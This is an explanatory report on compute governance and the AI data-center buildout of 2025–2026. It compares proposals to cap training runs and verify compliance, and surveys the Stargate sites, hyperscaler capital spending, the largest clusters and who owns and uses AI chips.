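# The AI data center buildout of 2025 and 2026 and the feasibility of limits on compute

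## Compute governance and the plans that rely on it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the term also covers the chips that supply it. Compute governance means using control over that hardware to influence which AI systems people build. Governments already do this to some extent by subsidizing domestic chip factories, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of high-performance chips to China. Under more ambitious proposals, governments would count the world's AI chips, monitor how their owners use them, and ban training runs above a set size. The goal is to slow or stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

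Since 2025, a few companies have spent record sums on AI data centers. Some of the sites draw a gigawatt or more of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. People who want limits on compute disagree about whether this construction boom helps or hurts their cause.

### Training, inference and the units

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the network and adjusts the weights a little after each batch, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, for customers or for the developer's own research.

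*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which set out the standard case for compute governance, describes training as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. After training, the developer can run many copies of the model, often on the same chips. A rule that limits training but not inference therefore needs a way to tell which one a data center's chips are being used for. The boundary between training and inference has also become less clear, because developers now get better results by training models further after the initial "pretraining" and by letting them work longer on each answer. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out, nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, rests on the assumption that ever larger pretraining runs drive progress.

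Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a law firm's guide to the subject, defines a FLOP, or floating-point operation, as one basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. The difference is like that between distance and speed, and confusing the two is the most common mistake in this field.

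Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in units of a standard chip. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define an H100-equivalent (H100e) as the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which is 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The length of a training run is its size in FLOP divided by the product of the number of H100e, the speed of each, and the fraction of that speed the developer achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50 percent utilization, which halves it, so the two adjustments cancel.

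DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by their account. On those assumptions the same run would take:

| Cluster size | Approximate power | Time for 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | 468 days |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | 47 days |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 4.7 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | 11 hours |

The bottom row is idealized, because real runs do not divide this neatly among chips. The power column assumes about a kilowatt per H100e, based on the rule of thumb in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) for a site of 10,000 H100e. The H100 itself draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the building use the remainder. At that ratio, a gigawatt (GW), or a thousand megawatts (MW), would supply about a million H100e, and more if the chips are newer and do more work per watt.

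A data center's power can be stated as IT power, which feeds the computing equipment, or as facility power, which also includes cooling and other overhead. If overhead equals a fifth of the computing load, a site with 1 GW of facility power has only about 830 MW for its computers. Announcements do not always specify which figure they give.

### Where the idea came from

Developers make AI out of data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues start by observing that data and algorithms are nearly impossible to contain. Anyone with a copy of a data set, an algorithm or a trained model can make another at almost no cost, without taking anything from the original owner, who may not notice. A chip is an expensive physical object that has to be kept somewhere, and only one company can use it at a time.

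"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" names four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because large-scale training and deployment often take thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a conspicuous amount of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from a particular buyer, which it can hardly do with an idea. It is quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical limit and an inspector can check it. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines used in fabrication. A government can use these properties to see who is building what, to steer chips toward some uses and away from others, or to enforce a prohibition.

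That last property concerns concentration among chipmakers, but later writers often rely on concentration among the users of chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on checking compliance with AI rules, lists as a separate advantage that few companies have the necessary computing power. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler also rely on concentration among users. They have reservations about letting a compute threshold decide what a developer must do, but think it defensible when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced actors. The buildout mostly affects this concentration among users, which may not last as long as the bottleneck in manufacturing.

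Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, disagreed widely about which of the mechanisms they described would be desirable at all. They warned that controls on compute could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs them. They also warned that the approach could fail because better algorithms and hardware could reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, some narrow models may already be dangerous at small scale, and controls give people a reason to evade them. They recommended exempting small-scale computing from controls.

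The first detailed scheme for checking a rule on training had come a year earlier, from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind). Shavit imagined an inspector facing a company or a rival state that would cheat only if it could still appear compliant. Looking at the building does not settle the matter, because training a beneficial model and training a harmful one take the same hardware. The scheme therefore works at three levels:

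- On the chip, built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, as a fingerprint of what it was working on.
- At the data center, the developer keeps a record of each training run, and the inspector checks that repeating the recorded steps would indeed produce the weights in the snapshots.
- In the supply chain, governments account for every chip from the factory onward, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

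The inspector needs to examine only a random sample. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a company's chips, an inspector who checks 300 of them at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that took part. This estimate does not hold if the company has other chips the inspector does not know about, so verification depends on tracking the chip supply chain as much as on cryptography.

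Shavit presented this as a high-level design with unsolved problems and acknowledged its limits. It works only if the most advanced models still require large training runs. It does nothing about existing models, since anyone with the weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Manufacturers had also already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible for any government to locate.

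### Four plans for a halt

Several groups have since built these ideas into proposals for stopping superintelligence. Four that come up often set limits on a single training run that differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. They also differ, less visibly, in what they assume about data centers.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, have the most fully drafted plan, with numbered treaty articles. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit large training runs, restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, and bring all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities, possibly for decades. The draft assumes that the vast majority of chips are in relatively few facilities, that the largest (100,000 H100e and up) are hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those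 down to about 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites of 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to places inspectors can monitor. Scher and colleagues think big secret state-run facilities probably do not exist yet, but that this could change.

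Miotti and colleagues propose three phases in *A Narrow Path*. National laws would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, international institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing that arrangement, and scientists would use the time to learn how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. ControlAI, the campaign group that publishes the plan, gives some of the regulatory details in a brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Data centers and cloud providers above a certain computing speed would need a license, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers. Such licensing depends on large sites having few enough operators to regulate individually, and on those operators being too visible to avoid applying.

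*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre first posted in November 2023 and revised in March 2025, calls for hard caps on the compute used to train and run a model, together with strict legal liability and safety licensing. Its chapter on methods, *How to not build AGI*, relies for much of the enforcement on the chips themselves, which could report their location, block connections to chips outside an approved group, or stop working unless someone renews their permission. On this view, once the law sets a limit, checking compliance requires the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies" and depends little on the number and size of the data centers.

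Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into hardware, a tracking system for chips and their buyers, and legal controls on production and export. They argue that a pause would be liable to collapse if any one of these were missing. They focus on chokepoints where chips leave the factory, change hands or reach a user, and they assume that a regulator who controls those points controls the large clusters downstream.

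Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, which differ in whether they try to find undeclared facilities. The MIRI draft and *A Narrow Path* both include measures for this, such as satellite surveillance and monitoring of power consumption. *Keep the Future Human* and the Pause Button include none. They rely on controls on the supply chain and the chips themselves, an approach that works for chips made after the rules take effect but is much weaker for chips already in warehouses.

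The importance of the buildings also depends on how far the hardware can be trusted. According to *Keep the Future Human*, the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version of chip-based controls. Scher and colleagues disagree, at least when the cheater is a state. They expect controls that could withstand a state to take another two to five years to develop, and they think the only options for now are to destroy the chips or gather them where inspectors have physical access. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are closer to Scher's view. They expect that technical monitoring, whether inside the chip or attached to it, will remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done. The location of the chips therefore matters for the next few years.

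### Two readings of the buildout

The buildout could make a limit on compute easier to enforce. A training cluster that fills a campus and draws as much power as a city is very hard to conceal. With most chips at a small number of such sites, inspectors could cover most of the world's AI compute almost at once and spend the following months on the remainder, which is how Scher and colleagues schedule their agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the operator of a centralized facility can also cut power to all its chips from a single point. In effect, companies have already done much of the consolidation that the MIRI draft would otherwise have to require, though they did it for commercial reasons.

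The opposing reading is based on who paid for the campus and why. The owners have money at stake, and governments have begun to treat large clusters as national assets. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, explains how to build multi-gigawatt clusters quickly in the United States and treats the existing energy system as the obstacle. It also observes that the hardware costs so much more than the electricity that a data center has to run around the clock, so leaving one idle is very expensive. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China were backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country, and that American lobbyists were arguing that safety rules would hand the lead to China. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement they propose would impose costs on industry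 and financial markets and give up the American lead.

Advocates of limits reply that a cap on training need not ruin the owners. The MIRI draft lets owners keep their chips and continue serving existing models. *Keep the Future Human* says the AI hardware industry could still be "enormous" under global limits. Some advocates also don't want to stop construction. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour oppose a US ban on new data centers, arguing that it would not directly address the danger, and call for a prohibition on superintelligence itself. The reply is reasonable up to a point, but it will more easily persuade an owner whose chips mostly serve customers than one who built a site to train the next, larger model.

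The two readings mostly concern different kinds of feasibility, so both could be right. A limit is technically feasible if governments that wanted it could enforce it, which means finding the hardware, checking its use and stopping a violation in time. It is politically feasible if governments would adopt it and keep to it when it became costly. Large, visible sites make a limit easier to enforce, but national ambition and the money already spent make governments less likely to adopt one. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical ones do. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will exists, and Scher and colleagues say that it does not. Only *Keep the Future Human* describes its measures as "politically feasible", and it starts by supposing a widespread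 and powerful desire to stop.

Some of the technical evidence also counts against the encouraging reading. Large training runs are concentrated in a few large data centers while they are legal, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that cheats would spread the work over many smaller sites under a prohibition. Scher and Thiergart therefore favor tracking chips over looking for secret buildings. The quantity of hardware matters too. Shavit worried about hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, while Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million. If an agreement broke down, whoever held a large site could resume at once, and the table above indicates how little time others would have to react. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this idle capacity "dry tinder" and warns that a badly run pause could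 end with more of it and a faster, more dangerous takeoff. Plan A is a newer proposal for a US–China deal, which its author Daniel Kokotajlo describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal fails, its drastic remedy is for each country to use kill switches to destroy the compute its rival has added since the deal began.

Technical and political feasibility also affect each other. Baker and colleagues think states may refuse to restrain themselves unless they can verify that others are doing the same, so better monitoring could make a deal easier to sign. Political will can also reduce the need for new technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet, and governments that badly wanted an agreement would grant that access. Governments may come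 to want one that much. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as shocks that produced deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

Waiting for a shock, however, makes limits on compute harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that requires 10,000 H100e today would need only 1,000 in a little over two years. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a project of the larger size, but are unsure about the smaller. Their draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as the use of chips. They defend the research restrictions as necessary, though they plainly dislike them.

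## What was built: spending, sites and power, 2025 to 2026

At the White House on January 21, 2025, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced Stargate, a new company that would build AI data centers for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) put the intended investment at $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion starting immediately. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. Oracle and MGX, an Emirati fund, also put in equity, and Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners. OpenAI presented the project as serving American leadership and national security as well as business. The announcement gave no figure for power, but Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, gives the goal as 10 GW in its profile *Stargate Abilene*.

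### Stargate after almost two years

By April 2026 Stargate had seven US sites, with planned facility power totaling more than 9 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, and its estimates are the main public source on individual sites.

| Site | Planned facility power | Construction began | Power source |
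|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Probably grid |

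Epoch AI expected five of the seven to finish at the end of 2028, which would just about meet the four-year promise. Stargate also has a site in the United Arab Emirates.

Abilene is the only US site known to be running. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, is building eight data center buildings there with about 103 MW of IT power each. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The first building started up in late September 2025 and the second in December, but then the work fell behind schedule. Crusoe's permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported in June that they were still not online. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts their start in late May. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch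 AI has counted the last two as running since November 1, which brings the site to 824 MW and about 1.02 million H100e. It inferred this from how long the third building took, and Oracle has given no date for the last two.

Abilene's power capacity is easy to misjudge, even though it is probably the most closely watched of the seven sites. In April, Epoch AI put its facility power at 0.6 GW. Oracle posted a few days later that 200 MW was operating, and a revised version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives 0.3 GW. Finished buildings also don't always stay on. Cleanview cites a report by The Information that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of faults in the power and cooling equipment.

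OpenAI and Oracle had also planned to expand Abilene to about 2 GW but dropped the plan in March 2026. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* suggested that OpenAI might prefer to house newer chips elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW site, with Crusoe still as the builder. The companies' decision therefore had little effect on the amount of construction in Abilene.

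Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site, has had more serious trouble. It is supposed to run on 2.45 GW of gas-powered fuel cells, so it needs a pipeline. The state twice refused the pipeline's route, and the pipeline's expected completion slipped to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In July the research firm SemiAnalysis thought the problem could delay the campus by a year or two, according to a Russian summary (ServerNews, 2026, *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные*). Two months later Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. The notice would let Oracle delay scheduled payments if the campus misses its 2028 date (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Oracle says the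 project is on schedule. It may be protecting itself early, but the notice suggests that it has some worries about the gas supply.

The Port Washington campus in Wisconsin may miss its planned start in the second half of 2027 because the regulator has not yet approved the work needed to connect it to the grid, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register. The other two Texas sites have had less public trouble, but neither had any power online in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*.

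### Capital spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more in the first nine months of 2026 than Stargate promised to spend over four years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an analyst's running tally of the four companies' capital spending, puts the nine-month total at over $515 billion, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. That quarter's spending was 84 percent of the total for all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. In the third quarter of 2025 they spent about $114 billion, an annual rate of more than $450 billion. Their guidance for 2026 is now $720 to 740 billion, almost three times the 2024 total.

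| Company | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance, as of January | 2026 guidance, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36bn | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $24bn | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $19bn | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $35bn | about $45bn | $140bn or more | $170bn |
| Total | $114bn | over $210bn | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

The 2025 column is calculated from Fitzgerald's growth rates, and Microsoft's two quarterly figures are the total minus the other three companies' figures. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate. The tally matches the company statements it quotes. Google reported $51.4 billion for the quarter, and Amazon repeated its outlook of about $220 billion for the year.

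These totals are only a rough guide to spending on AI. Amazon's $78.7 billion covers the whole company, including $51.1 billion for its cloud business, AWS. But the four-company total leaves out Oracle, which spent $28.5 billion in its latest fiscal quarter, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, according to Wheatley. It also leaves out SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which owns the world's largest site, and may miss data centers that a company leases from a partner instead of building.

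About 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which last around six years. The other 35 percent went on data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Most of the money therefore goes into hardware that a company will want to replace within the decade, while the buildings and power connections can serve several generations of chips.

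The four companies would need to spend another $205 to $225 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet their guidance. They have told investors to expect an increase in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year unless the AI market slows seriously.

### The largest sites

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or about 20.4 GW of facility power. New York City's peak demand is about 11 GW, though this comparison slightly overstates the data centers' power use because they draw only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The five largest have 4.4 GW of IT power, 28 percent of the total.

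| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
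| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

Epoch AI converts chips to H100e using their peak speed at 8-bit precision. New Carlisle is second by power but third by computing capacity because its Amazon-designed Trainium chips provide about 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene.

The ranking is approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so the top two sites could easily be in the wrong order. They swapped places during November. On the 6th, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Even so, every site in the table has more than seven times the 100,000 H100e at which the MIRI draft treats a site as hard to hide.

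The share of the world's compute in sites like these is less certain. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44 percent of global AI compute. Some of the rest may be in large foreign sites that Epoch AI has not found, but it also says that data centers under 100 MW are harder to find and add up to a significant amount. An inspectorate that started with every site in the database would have covered a little under half of the world's AI compute, which is a good start but well short of the "vast majority" that the MIRI draft relies on.

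The largest site that Epoch AI tracks by planned size is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power due in 2028. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. The agency also finds that power production and distribution are barely keeping up.

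### How fast the record has grown

In August 2024 the largest AI data center had the capacity of about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the ten records that sites set from then until May 2026 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. Because there are only ten points and each is an estimate, Epoch AI tested the result by randomly altering the data a thousand times within its margins of error and refitting the line. Most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling time of five to ten months. The trend has held since. Extended to the end of November 2026, the trend line gives about 1.4 million H100e, and Colossus 2 has 1.475 million.

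The record for the largest data center changed hands six times among Amazon, Microsoft and Meta between June 2025 and May 2026, and SpaceXAI took it soon afterward. A limit on only the leading company would therefore have lost most of its effect within months. The largest data center does not necessarily hold the largest training cluster, because an owner can divide a site among several jobs or use several sites for one job.

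Measured in IT power, the record has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, mostly because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. That doubling time means power grows about 2.3 times a year, while computing capacity grows 3.3 times, so capacity per megawatt at the record sites must have risen by roughly 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same figure for the yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware generally. The ranges are too wide to read much into such a close match, but the explanation is sound. A site with a fixed power supply can therefore still gain a great deal of compute when its owner replaces the chips.

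In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that no site would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two new sites, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would bring the record for site capacity back to the trend. At the end of October, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the projected capacity of Cedar Rapids from about 3.7 million H100e to 2.25 million. Colossus 2 is still growing and should reach about 1.8 million H100e early in 2027.

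### How companies build a gigawatt site

Developers look for power first, and where they find it largely decides where they build. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven, Cleanview reports, and the largest utility in Ohio stopped taking requests. Developers that want to build their own power plants also face a wait, because the large combined-cycle gas turbines that utilities use now take up to seven years to arrive. These delays have pushed developers toward behind-the-meter power from smaller machines, such as turbines adapted from jet engines, and toward states such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes, less red tape. For the Shackelford County site, the developer ordered more than 670 piston engines.

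Permits can take days or years. In 2024 Texas gave Crusoe permission to build a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene six days after the company applied. In New Jersey, the builders of a data center for Microsoft have secured 400 MW of ship engines but have repeatedly failed to get the air permit to run them. If they cannot get a "minor" permit, they will have to apply for a "major" one, which Cleanview says would take years.

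Once a company has its power and permits, construction is fairly quick. Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings at Abilene around the end of May 2024 and started on the structures in September. By late June 2025 the first building was close to finished, with its chillers (large refrigeration units that cool the computers) in place, and Oracle had begun delivering racks of chips. Filling the building with about 50,000 Nvidia chips took around three more months. The whole process, from bare land to a working building, took 16 months, with the stages overlapping throughout. When Epoch AI has no better information, it assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers the interior work, the racks and the network.

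SpaceXAI built faster at Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to the end of February 2025 and the first 239 MW of IT power to October 19, less than eight months later. The company started with an existing building, so it could begin work on power and cooling immediately. It put its gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved sooner. The second cluster came online in April 2026 and a much larger expansion followed in June, bringing the site to 946 MW about 15 and a half months after land clearing began.

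Any plan that counts on advance warning depends on these times. A government that noticed the land clearing at Abilene would have had more than a year before the first chips ran, but at Memphis it would have had less than eight months. A builder that already had an empty warehouse and a power supply could presumably shorten the warning time further.

### Plans against delivery

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when each of five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. The same five now lead the table of largest sites, and all of them were later than forecast.

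| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | By June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Probably not reached by late November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Probably not reached by late November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

The date for New Carlisle comes from Cleanview. The other dates are based on Epoch AI's later figures for IT power, multiplied by the 1.2 to 1.4 that it normally allows for overhead. Epoch AI had called the Atlanta site a borderline case from the start. Some of the apparent slippage may come from revised estimates rather than slow construction, but the errors are all in the same direction.

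Abilene missed its builder's schedule by a similar margin. When the frame of the last building went up in November 2025, the campus was expected to be finished in mid-2026, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. If Epoch AI is right about the last two buildings, the campus was finished four or five months late, after 29 months of work. Building a power plant on site was supposed to be faster than waiting for the utility, but New Carlisle, which runs on grid power and was started at about the same time, had roughly five times Abilene's capacity by March 2026. Two sites are too few to show which approach is faster, especially since a developer starting now might wait much longer for grid power than Amazon did at New Carlisle.

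Delays of a few months are typical of sites where construction was well advanced. Projects still waiting for a pipeline or a grid connection, like the Stargate sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin, could be delayed much longer, and some will never open. At least 47 large US data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026, according to a count that the Financial Times reported in October and that 정 (2026) summarized in Korean in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. The count combines late projects with abandoned ones, so it doesn't measure how much capacity the country has lost. So far the setbacks have hardly changed what the largest companies plan to spend. In October, Microsoft lowered its spending guidance for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity.

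## Who owns and uses the largest clusters

The number of parties worldwide that a limit on compute would have to bind depends on which kind of party it applies to. At Stargate Abilene, for example, a rule could apply to the builder (Crusoe), the chips' owner (Oracle), their user (OpenAI) or their designer (Nvidia), or it could work through the state or federal government.

| Kind of party | Smallest group that matters | What the group accounts for |
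|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | 5 US hyperscalers | 71% of AI compute, end of 2025 |
| Site operators | Over 60 in China alone | Unknown |
| Frontier developers | 5 | Probably under half of AI compute, end of 2025 |
| Host states | 2 (United States and China) | Almost 90% of known AI clusters by capacity, 2025 |
| Chip makers | 1 to 3 companies at each critical step | Nearly all advanced AI chips outside China's own supply chain |

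### Chip owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, provided almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents.

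Epoch AI estimates how many chips each of five designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon) has sold, then divides them among the buyers. It assigns all of Google's and Amazon's own chips to the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's stock, are harder to assign. Nvidia has said several times that large cloud companies, a group that usually excludes Meta, bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI splits that revenue using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta 13 percent, Amazon and Google 9 percent each, and Oracle 7 or 8 percent.

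The estimate of the five companies' combined share is more reliable than the split between them, but it has also changed. In another version, Epoch AI put the combined share at about two-thirds, up from around 60 percent. Both versions show a rise, but it may not have continued into 2026, since Nvidia said that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter ending in January. Epoch AI had not finalized any 2026 figures when it calculated the 71 percent share.

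All five hyperscalers are American, so a US law could reach most of the world's AI compute without a treaty. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent. Much of the remainder belongs to smaller cloud companies and other buyers that Epoch AI cannot break down in detail.

### Site operators

The company that owns the chips often doesn't own the building. Oracle has told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment, because it leases its data centers. Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers, and outside investors will own part of Meta's Hyperion site, as Epoch AI notes. A single cluster can therefore have a landlord, a chip owner, an intermediary and a user, spread across several countries.

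No one has a good count of the companies that lease out data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centers in China, run by over 60 companies, and more than 5,000 elsewhere. These totals include ordinary data centers with few or no AI chips, so a compute cap would affect far fewer. The data on China is also poor. Several of the largest companies leasing out data centers there have never listed on a stock exchange, and published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

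A licensing scheme for data centers, like the one in ControlAI's brief, would have to deal with this longer and less certain list. Operators are still useful to a regulator because they control physical access and power. An inspector who needs to enter a building or shut it down will probably have to go through them.

### Frontier developers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the newest estimates of who uses the chips. Epoch AI published it in September, and the estimates cover the end of 2025 and include research, training and inference.

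| Developer | Compute used, Dec 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

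The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to H100e using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a very close result, 1.64 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a larger error in the Anthropic figure, which depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW.

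The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were in operation. The five developers' share was therefore between 38 and 51 percent, which fits Epoch AI's judgment that it was probably less than half. The rest runs advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and image and video generators, among other things.

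A rule that named these five companies would leave at least half of the world's AI compute available to anyone else who wanted to train a large model. It would also miss some capable competitors. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with the G7 and its partners in AI models, although no Chinese developer is among the five. A cap that applies to any training run above a certain size avoids the problem, but it would require monitoring everyone who could carry one out.

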